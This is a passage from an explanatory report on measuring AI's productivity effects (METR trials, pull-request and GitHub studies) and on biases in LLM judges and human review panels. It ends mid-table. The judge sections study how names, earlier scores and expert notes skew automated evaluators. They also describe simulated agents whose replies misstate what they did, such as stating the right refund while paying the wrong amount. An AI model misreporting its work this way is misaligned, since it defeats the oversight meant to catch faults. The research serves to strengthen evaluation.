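METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
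| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that tasks took less time with AI. Both new intervals include zero, but the larger problem was which tasks and developers were missing. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Other developers declined to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI.

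Random assignment can't fix this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. On 60 of them AI makes no difference, and on the other 40 it halves the time, so it saves 20% overall. If the developers withhold 30 of those 40, the experiment will measure a saving of only about 7%.

| Invented tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Change |
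|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| The 70 submitted | 70 | 65 | −7% |

This example assumes that the developers know which tasks AI speeds up. If they were guessing, the 30 withheld tasks would include, on average, 18 ordinary ones and 12 fast ones. The remaining 70 would take 56 hours with AI, and the experiment would correctly measure a saving of 20%. The size of the bias therefore depends on how accurate the developers' beliefs are, which is part of what the experiment was meant to test. The first trial showed that developers could be badly wrong about AI's average effect, but they may still have known which tasks it helped with most.

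METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and that AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025. This is plausible given how much the tools had improved. But METR bases the second judgment on conversations with participants, and the first trial gave good reason to distrust developers' reports of their own speed.

Some developers were also less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks only when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without it will be shorter, which makes AI look less useful than it is. Abandoning tasks after the coin flip makes the comparison unfair. The comparison is still fair when developers withhold a task before the coin flip, though it then covers an unrepresentative set of tasks. Unfinished tasks were less of a problem in the first trial, where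 developers left seven undone without AI and six with it.

The missing data had other causes besides belief in AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. Some also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

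### Speed and value in METR's survey

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast on tasks because of AI. METR also asked three questions about how AI affected the value of respondents' work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

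Gains in speed and value can differ even if everyone reports them accurately, because people choose different work once AI makes some tasks much faster. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing a program. AI cuts the time for a program change from five hours to one, but each document still takes an hour.

| | Documents per day | Program changes per day | Hours this work would take without AI |
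|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 | 0.8 | 8 |
| With AI | 4 | 4 | 24 |

The engineer's new workload takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 24 without it, a speedup of 3 times. The old workload would take 4.8 hours with AI, a speedup of only 1.67 times. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and program changes, so a lot of one can't fully make up for a lack of the other. Value then rises from √3.2 = 1.79 to √16 = 4, a factor of 2.24. If the engineer were surveyed about how long today's work would have taken without AI, the answer would imply a factor of 3, which overstates the gain in value.

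The survey results fit this pattern, but that doesn't make either figure accurate. METR designed two of the value questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. Developers in the first trial believed they had a similar gain at about the same time, when they were actually working more slowly. The two groups did different work, but their agreement shows how survey answers can be consistent and still be wrong.

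METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both were overstating the gain. Two other people's descriptions of what AI had done seemed doubtful. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the improvement was more in speed or quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. These reviews were informal and could reflect METR's own expectations, but they are a reason to distrust the highest answers.

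METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or led them to overcorrect. AI may also help less with the kind of work they do.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. Enthusiasts may welcome the chance to describe AI's benefits in a survey, but they have a reason to avoid an experiment that takes AI away. Belief in AI could therefore bias the survey and the experiment in opposite directions.

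METR has also used a model, instead of the workers themselves, to estimate time savings. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff spent, depending on the person.

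METR asked several of the staff for their own estimates, and all were lower than the judge's. The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one person, nearly half the estimated time was for things that person wouldn't have done without AI. METR treats the savings as a rough upper limit on the gain in productivity, which seems right.

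### Which record counts as success

Using company records avoids asking for anyone's opinion, but someone still has to choose what to count. A popular choice is the *pull request*, a set of proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before the team merges it into the program. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to help double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

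The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of the increase may have had causes other than AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, while adjusting for changes across the whole company. Their main estimate is that AI use at April 2026 levels multiplied output by 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so all of these estimates are less reliable than one from a randomised trial.

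A public target gives people a reason to raise the count without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found little sign of this. Output rose when each developer began using AI, rather than when the company announced the target. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, though this is weaker evidence because AI may use more lines to do the same job. The number of files in each pull request didn't fall, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole.

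The same company looks less successful when judged by its level of human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing a change, and people were now reading less of the code. Incident databases have a similar limitation, because someone has to report a harm before it is entered.

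The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain METR's first result, since the projects in that trial were about ten years old on average.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table sums the effects of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, and a *release* is a version packaged for people to use.

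| What is counted | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

This evidence suggests that AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by 180%, but output, measured in releases, by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Wordier code may explain part of the increase in lines of code, but it wouldn't directly raise the number of commits.

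The figures for releases are less certain than the others because they cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting AI. The agents that work alone add nothing to the last row because they can't publish releases themselves.

People may adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make any tool appear to raise output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products that don't use AI. A paid GitHub subscription, the negative control, showed no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting increase of 23%, some of which Docker may have caused. The equivalent increase for agents that work alongside a developer was 109%, so busy periods are unlikely to explain most of it.

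The number of new apps grew in three of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. App store data also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

Even within one company, the size of the gain from AI tools depends on how it is measured. Kwa (2026) collected several figures for Anthropic. Kwa is a METR researcher giving a personal view, and some colleagues disagree with it.

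| Measure at Anthropic | Gain |
|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Employees' median estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Kwa's estimate of each researcher's effective output | About 2.5 times |
| Anthropic's statement on its overall pace of AI progress, April 2026 | Well short of 2 times |

The employees' estimate is half the increase in code, so self-reported gains aren't always higher than recorded ones. The last figure is consistent with the others because progress in AI depends on computing power as well as researchers' work.

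Kwa estimates the productivity gain from the amount of code written. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI helped with nothing else, eight times as much code would make the researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive, by the same kind of formula as in METR's example. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code most. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, the real increase in code is only 4.4-fold, and the estimated gain falls to about 2.

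The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances their research. Kwa acknowledges that they may not, partly because writing code with AI can be fun. If they overrate AI, as the developers in the first trial did, they may spend too much time producing code, and the company's records will also overstate the gain.

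## Bias from labels and cues in automated judges

Developers use language models as judges to score work that people don't have time to read. They give the judge a prompt containing instructions, the scoring criteria and the work. The judge calculates a probability for each possible next word or number and outputs one as its score or verdict. For an agent's multi-step task, the judge may receive a log of every step or only the final reply. Some judges can run code or query a database to check the work.

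The judge processes the whole prompt as one sequence, so a filename or a reviewer's note can affect the score just as the work itself can. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, add that models learn about real people and companies in training, and that a famous name in the prompt can cause this knowledge to affect the score. This bias is easier to test in a model than in a person because an experimenter can show the judge the same text hundreds of times, changing only the name, and the judge, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, won't remember its earlier answers.

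### Names on the work

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one blog post on each of ten topics. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no author named, with the true authors named, and with two sets of false names. The name Claude generally raised a post's scores and the name Gemini lowered them, regardless of which model wrote it. The table shows how often two of the judges picked their own post as the best of the three on a topic.

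| Judge | No name | True name | False name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 60% | 18% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |

False names moved such preferences by up to 50 percentage points, but moved ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by no more than 12. Some of that difference is expected, because a small change in ratings can change which post comes first. The experiment also changed all three names at once, so a post could lose votes because another post had received a better name. Saraf and colleagues suggest that the judges acquired these preferences in training, but they didn't test this.

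Newer models seem to respond less to names, though the comparison isn't straightforward. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Popov had written all four and changed only the filename, which named a person, an AI model or nobody. Each judge scored each version 152 times, for 10,944 scores. Naming an AI model changed the average score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the direction differed between judges. But the 12 points in the earlier study were a maximum, so the closer comparison is the largest gap Popov found between two filenames on one document, which was 0.85 points, or 8.5 on a 100-point scale.

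The effect also varied from document to document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Popov repeated the experiment with 90 texts by AI models. About 63% of the variation due to filenames was consistent across texts for the GPT and Gemini judges, but only 18% was for Claude, so the average effect alone would not show most of Claude's bias.

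When a judge sees model names, it is hard to tell whether it favours its own work or is swayed by a model's reputation. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore left names out in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so that writing style could not identify the model. The same ten models then judged 400 matched pairs of these selections in 4,800 runs. The prompt described each selection as the judge's own or as another model's, sometimes falsely.

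Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, with increases in all four qualities the judges rated. Who had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. Six of the ten judges scored selections labelled as their own higher than unlabelled ones, and those labelled as another model's lower.

When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21 on a ten-point scale, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A simple halo effect would have raised all of them. The fall in feasibility is the weakest of these results (p = 0.016) and wouldn't be statistically significant after a simple correction for the five scores tested.

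### Endorsements and past decisions

Camuffo and colleagues asked an AI model to answer as an investor and say which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They then added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi, who is one of the researchers, backed "this model". Naming Thiel or Musk, who are both famous in the technology industry, moved the answers by about 13 percentage points compared with naming Kazemi. The researchers ran each version 20 times but always used the same two business models, so the result may not hold for others.

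The judge may also have been right to give the endorsement some weight. An investor's backing is evidence about a business, and a rich backer can help it succeed. Neither reason would apply if the judge were asked how well each plan was written. Giving weight to some other cues is harder to defend. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured creative writing labelled as new (2025) over writing labelled as old (1950), a shift of 16% in its verdicts. Gemini's shift was 4%.

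Recorded outcomes can have much larger effects. A company that uses a model to decide refunds may show it decisions on similar past cases. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested the effect of such decisions on 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved on some tries and denied on others. They showed the models three near-copies of each request as past cases. Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", without changing the facts, raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

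In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game because an update had removed an advertised feature. DeepSeek approved the request in zero of six tries when the past decisions were denials, and in six of six when they were approvals.

One reason to show a model past decisions is to keep its judgments consistent with them, so some of this effect is desirable. But in half of the labelled conditions, the recorded decisions contradicted the researchers' reading of the policy, and the models still followed those decisions. The researchers also chose close calls, where a cue can have the most effect. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, switching the decisions changed DeepSeek's approval rate by only 9 points.

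### Earlier scores and expert verdicts

Some developers have a model revise a piece of work until a judge passes it, and the judge may see the score it gave in the previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such scores on eight judges. The judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score, which was a random number below 4.

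Across 192,000 attempted evaluations, seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when they saw this information. Average scores fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and their pass rates fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. One Llama model showed no clear change. The attempt number may have contributed to the effect, since it always appeared with the score.

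The judges could not have known that the scores were random. A real failing score would be some evidence of a problem, but only weak evidence, because the scores were for an earlier version and the judges had the full text of the new one.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two ways to stop an earlier score from influencing GPT-4.1's rating of one summary, and neither helped. Seeing the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.63 when GPT-4.1 had to analyse the text step by step, and by 0.46 when the prompt told it to disregard earlier scores. This warning worked better on 219 messages from an industrial compliance system. Without it, seeing a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. With it, accuracy was 74% whether or not GPT-4.1 saw the label. A warning that works on one task may therefore not work on another.

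A judge that can inspect the evidence has less reason to rely on someone else's verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tests four such judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges could run code, search files or query databases to decide whether agents had completed tasks from five datasets. The researchers then added a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict to the judge's.

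Because of the note, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one task, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but failed the agent because of the note. Brown and colleagues had three language models classify these reversals. By that classification, Sonnet had reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert in 67% of its reversals, and Opus had done so in 75%. In the rest, the judge had invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon.

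On four of the five datasets, a false report of failure overturned more of the judges' correct verdicts than a false report of success did. If the same holds for real reviews, an undeserved bad reputation would hurt an agent more than an undeserved good one would help it.

When one added line told Sonnet not to defer to earlier verdicts, it changed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. The note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong. Suppose Sonnet judges 100 tasks and gets 80 right without the note. With the note, it would change about 14 correct verdicts to wrong ones and correct 6 wrong ones. With the extra line as well, it would change 4 correct verdicts and correct about 2 wrong ones. Leaving out the note would be better than either, unless the reviewer who wrote it was right much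 more often than the judge.

### Faults that the final reply doesn't show

A judge can also make mistakes because it sees too little of an agent's work. If it reads only the final reply, it can't tell a careful agent from a careless one that happened to get the right result.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured this with a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent had to follow a set procedure before giving a refund. Of the 400 runs, 100 were correct and 300 each contained one deliberately inserted fault. A fairly small model, Qwen2.5 14B, judged each run from the customer's request and the agent's reply.

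The judge missed 39% of all the faults and 55% of those that left the result correct, such as skipping the eligibility check for a customer who turned out to be eligible. These figures overstate how well the judge detects faults, because it also flagged 33% of the correct runs. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the matching correct run, so the judge had the same information about both. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Across all the faults with a matching correct run, it flagged the faulty version only 16 percentage points more often than the correct one.

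Some of the hidden faults did affect the result. In 75 runs the agent refunded the wrong amount, but its reply stated the right one. A judge that reads only the reply therefore relies on the agent's account of the outcome.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that hadn't changed the reply and none of the 100 correct runs. But it flagged only 18% of runs where the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise to its reply, such as saying it had also cancelled a subscription. A judge may therefore need separate instructions to compare the reply with the steps, but Mohammadi didn't test this.

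The percentages depend on which faults Mohammadi chose to insert, and a stronger model would probably do better on faults that affect the reply. No model could detect the other 200 faults from the request and reply alone. These results don't show how often such faults occur in practice. Mohammadi also had a model act as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all of them cases of stopping too early. The judge that read only replies flagged 11 of the 13, while the judge that checked steps flagged 6. However, the judge that read only replies also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, compared with 4 for the judge that checked steps.

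### What to remove from the prompt

The most direct protection is to leave information that shouldn't affect the score out of the judge's prompt. A developer can remove the names of models, companies and authors, replace filenames with random codes, and delete endorsements, attempt numbers and earlier scores. If the judge is rating how carefully an agent worked, the prompt should include the agent's steps but not whether the customer was happy with the result. If an earlier reviewer's verdict is useful, the developer can combine it with the judge's score afterwards.

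The examples in a judge's prompt can also bias its ratings. Ahmad and J. (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, found that a judge of answers about videos accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers when most of its examples were acceptances. Examples that were mostly rejections had no matching effect. A developer could therefore make a model look better by accident, but can avoid this by using equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples.

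A text's style remains after the name is removed. In Popov's second experiment, the GPT and Gemini judges scored texts from their own model families 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected even when the filename contained no name, while Claude scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower. Chae and colleagues found no such preference for a judge's own unlabelled work after adjusting for quality and each judge's harshness. Their materials contained no text written by the models, so style may explain why the two studies' results differ.

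Using a better judge reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model changed 32% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places, and that a stronger model, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 15%. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that order hardly affected the 2026 language models they tested. But it did affect all eight of the cheaper models they tested, which return a probability for each answer instead of writing text. Several of these eight also favoured an answer if the prompt said that most people preferred it or that a famous model had written it.

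No list of cues will be complete. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used one model to search for unknown biases in others, and reported between 14 and 48 per judge, including a preference for unusual information. Some of these may be noise, because the search counted any increase in a judge's error rate as a bias, however small. The findings are still a reason to test the actual prompt a judge will receive, not only the cues researchers have already studied.

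### Scoring with and without the cue

To test a cue, a developer can have the judge score the same items with and without it. The judge should also score every item a second time without the cue, because some verdicts change from one run to the next anyway. Lukassen and colleagues call the difference the *excess*:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat.

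Suppose a judge passes or fails 200 agent runs. The judge then grades the same runs three more times, first without any cue, then with a note saying that an earlier reviewer failed the run, and then with the name of the agent's developer. The table compares the verdicts from each repeat with the original ones.

| Invented test of 200 runs | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | Verdicts changed | Change in pass rate |
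|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain repeat | 6 | 6 | 12 (6%) | 0 |
| Earlier failing verdict | 34 | 6 | 40 (20%) | −14 points |
| Developer's name | 20 | 20 | 40 (20%) | 0 |

The excess is 14 percentage points (20% − 6%) for both cues, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 20. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the lower end of this interval is above 5 points, which it is for both cues. The earlier verdict made the judge harsher. The developer's name left the pass rate unchanged because it helped some runs and hurt as many others, as filenames did with some of Popov's documents. Comparing only the pass rates would therefore have missed the name's effect.

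Without the plain repeat, the developer would have attributed all 40 changes to the cue. The figures from Brown and colleagues have this weakness. The researchers reduced random changes by taking the majority of three verdicts both with and without the note, but their rates still include any that remained.

The excess shows that a cue affects verdicts, but not whether it makes them worse. To find that out, the developer needs some runs with known answers, such as correct runs and copies with an inserted fault. The developer can then count how many verdicts the cue changes from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Such audited samples can also help correct a judge's scores, as a later section explains.

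A test for label bias should present the work exactly as the judge will receive it in use. A filename naming Claude raised Claude's score by about 0.7 points when Popov pasted the exam answer into the prompt, but lowered it by about 0.3 when the judge opened the same document as an uploaded file.

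## Collecting ratings without showing the outcome

A developer can delete a filename or an earlier score from an automated judge's prompt, but can't make expert reviewers forget an accident they already know about. Panel organisers can still control what reviewers read and in what order, and they should plan this in advance. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, an overview of how medical researchers keep information that could bias them from patients and staff, warns that no analysis can reliably correct for the bias afterwards.

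### The procedure

For a panel that grades AI companies on their safety practices, the procedure has five steps:

1. Decide which outcomes may count. The organisers do this for each quality before they collect any evidence, and publish the list with a date. For a grade on whistleblowing, they might allow evidence that a company enforced a non-disparagement agreement but exclude lawsuits over harm to users. If they write the list after an accident, they will have a particular company in mind.
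2. Collect grades before anyone knows the results. If a company is about to release a model, reviewers grade its preparations before the release. The organisers then give a dated copy of the grades to an outside body. Or they can publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, which would no longer match if anybody changed a grade.
3. Remove names and incident history from the evidence. This step deals with events that have already happened. A staff member who won't be grading replaces the names of companies, models and people with codes, and blanks out any incident that the list from the first step doesn't allow.
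4. Grade one quality at a time. Reviewers grade every company's model testing and hand in those grades before they receive the files on governance, preferably some days later. The codes should change between sessions, so that nobody can connect "Company C" with its earlier grade. Using different reviewers for each quality works better still, but needs more people.
5. Reveal the incident history and collect a second grade. Reviewers explain any change in writing, and the organisers publish both grades.

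The last step needs a comparison, because reviewers may change some grades just because they are looking a second time. For some of the files, the organisers should add a page of neutral facts, such as where the company has offices, instead of the incident history. If grades fall from 2.6 to 2.2 after the history and from 2.6 to 2.5 after the neutral page, the history accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 fall.

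That drop in grades is outcome contamination, though some of it may be reasonable. The drop probably understates the effect of the history, because reviewers who remember their first grade may stay close to it, as many of Baron and Hershey's students did.

### What medical trials show about blinding

Medical researchers have measured the effect of blinding on a large scale. In a trial, a blinded assessor judges whether a patient has improved without knowing which treatment the patient received, while an unblinded assessor knows and may hope that the new treatment works.

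A few trials have both blinded and unblinded assessors rate the same patients. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients and yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a wound had healed. They compared the assessors' odds ratios, meaning the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it. A lower odds ratio makes the treatment look better. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.50, for example, unblinded assessors would typically have found 0.32.

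In the median trial, changing the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed this gap, so a panel can't rule out bias by showing that its blinded and unblinded grades mostly agree. Unblinded assessors recorded fewer failures in both groups, but the reduction was 35% among patients who had the new treatment and 18% among the others.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) did the same for 16 trials that rated outcomes on scales, such as the severity of Parkinson's disease. A safety grade is more like these scales than like a yes-or-no verdict. Unblinded assessors found a benefit 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did. This exaggerated the blinded estimate by 68%, though the confidence interval for that figure is wide, from 14% to 230%.

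Three of the same researchers later worked on MetaBLIND, a much larger study that found no average effect of blinding (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*). It compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. In the 397 trials with subjective outcomes judged by assessors, the unblinded odds ratio was 1.01 times the blinded one (0.86 to 1.18). The most subjective outcomes showed no clear sign of a larger bias.

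Chance may explain part of the disagreement. The two intervals for odds ratios overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a true exaggeration of about 10% would fit both.

MetaBLIND also compared different trials with different patients. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that unblinded trials may admit a wider range of patients and control their treatment less strictly. That could make a treatment look less effective and so cancel out the bias. They adjusted for four other differences, such as trial size, and the result hardly changed, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Some assessors in "blinded" trials may also have found out who received what, which would make the two groups of trials more alike than they appear.

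However, trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors are rare and may not be typical. Of the 21 in the first review, 15 tested surgery or another procedure. The two kinds of assessor also didn't always see the same evidence. In some trials of wrinkle treatments, the blinded assessors judged photographs, while the doctor who gave the treatment examined the patient in person.

Comparing assessments of the same patients is still the better test of whether knowledge changes a judgment, because differences between patients can't explain the result. Later reviews mostly support an effect, but their estimates of its size differ. In *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) put the ratio at 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the evidence as high-certainty. In *The impact of blinding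 on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) found ratios of 0.86 within trials and 0.82 between trials. Their only adjusted figure, 1.04, comes from the MetaBLIND data, so it isn't independent support for MetaBLIND.

Newer evidence also points against a general effect. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* covers 858 trials and gives a ratio of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) for side effects, with almost the same result for subjective ones. Patients notice many side effects themselves, so the assessor may have less to decide.

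The average benefit of blinding assessors is therefore uncertain. It probably varies with how much judgment the assessor has to use, and reviewers of AI companies have to use a great deal. But these trials hid the treatment from assessors, whereas blinding a safety panel would mean hiding an accident. The panel's situation is closer to the experiments in which anaesthesiologists reviewed mild and severe injuries, and to those in which principals couldn't see luck until they had decided on a punishment.

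The medical reviews also show that redaction is practical. Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored each trial for possible flaws using copies of the papers with the key results blanked out, and nobody saw a result by accident. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, all 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they had maintained it, which is why a panel that claims to be blinded should publish its method.

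### Why the dates matter

Investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance conduct, known as ESG ratings. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared two copies of the ESG ratings for 2011 to 2017 from Refinitiv, a financial data company, one downloaded in September 2018 and the other in September 2020. Between the two copies, a firm's score for the same year fell by a median of 18%. Only 70% of the ratings in the top tenth of one copy were also in the top tenth of the other.

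Refinitiv changed its scoring method in April 2020 and applied the new method to old scores. The change tended to raise the environmental and social scores of firms whose shares had done well in the year being scored, relative to those of other firms.

The change also made the ratings look better at predicting returns. In the 2018 copy, a firm's environmental and social score was almost unrelated to its later stock returns. In the 2020 copy, firms that scored one standard deviation higher had returns 0.94 percentage points a year higher. Someone who saw only the 2020 copy would think the ratings had predicted returns, but no investor could have used those scores at the time.

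Berg and colleagues argue that Refinitiv had a motive, because investors prefer to buy ratings that predict returns, but the pattern alone doesn't prove this. The new method gave firms zero instead of half marks for certain unreported items. If successful firms report more, they would have gained even if nobody at Refinitiv had looked at their returns. But Refinitiv chose the new method after the returns were known, so the rewritten scores can't show what its ratings would have predicted in advance.

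Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* quotes a Refinitiv spokesperson who called the charge of secrecy "patently false" and said the company had announced the 2020 change and discussed it with clients beforehand. Berg and colleagues agree that Refinitiv announced that change, but their complaint about secrecy concerns later ones. Between 9 February and 23 March 2021, 86% of the old scores changed again, mostly by small amounts, although the underlying data had changed in only 6% of cases. News of misconduct explained almost none of these changes.

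An AI index should therefore keep the original grades from every edition, even if it regrades old files under new criteria. The new grades are better for comparing years, but only the originals can show whether the grades predicted later incidents.

Refinitiv began selling dated copies of its ratings in January 2021. The *Methodology Review and Change Management Policy Statement* (2026) commits LSEG, which now owns the ratings, to publishing a version history, a date and a reason for each material change of method. For smaller changes, LSEG promises only to keep internal records and to notify the public "where appropriate". This is a weakness because many small changes can add up to a large one.

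### How many reviewers a test needs

An index's organisers may want to know whether incident history affects their own panel's grades. The simplest test gives every reviewer the same company's file and adds the incident history to half of the copies. Suppose the history lowers a grade by 0.3 on a four-point scale, and reviewers who read the same version differ with a standard deviation of 0.7. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the number of reviewers needed in each group is

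n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² / 0.3² ≈ 85.5, which rounds up to 86.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A panel of seven reviewers, like the one for the AI Safety Index, would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the effect. Seven reviewers could detect the effect reliably this way only if the history lowered grades by nearly two points.

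Whether more files per reviewer would help depends on why reviewers disagree. Suppose half of the variance (0.7² = 0.49) comes from some reviewers being harsher than others on every file, 30% from reviewers' settled opinions of particular files, and 20% from variation that would occur even if the same person graded the same file again. These shares are invented, but organisers can estimate the real ones from a pilot.

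| Design | Reviewers needed | Grades collected |
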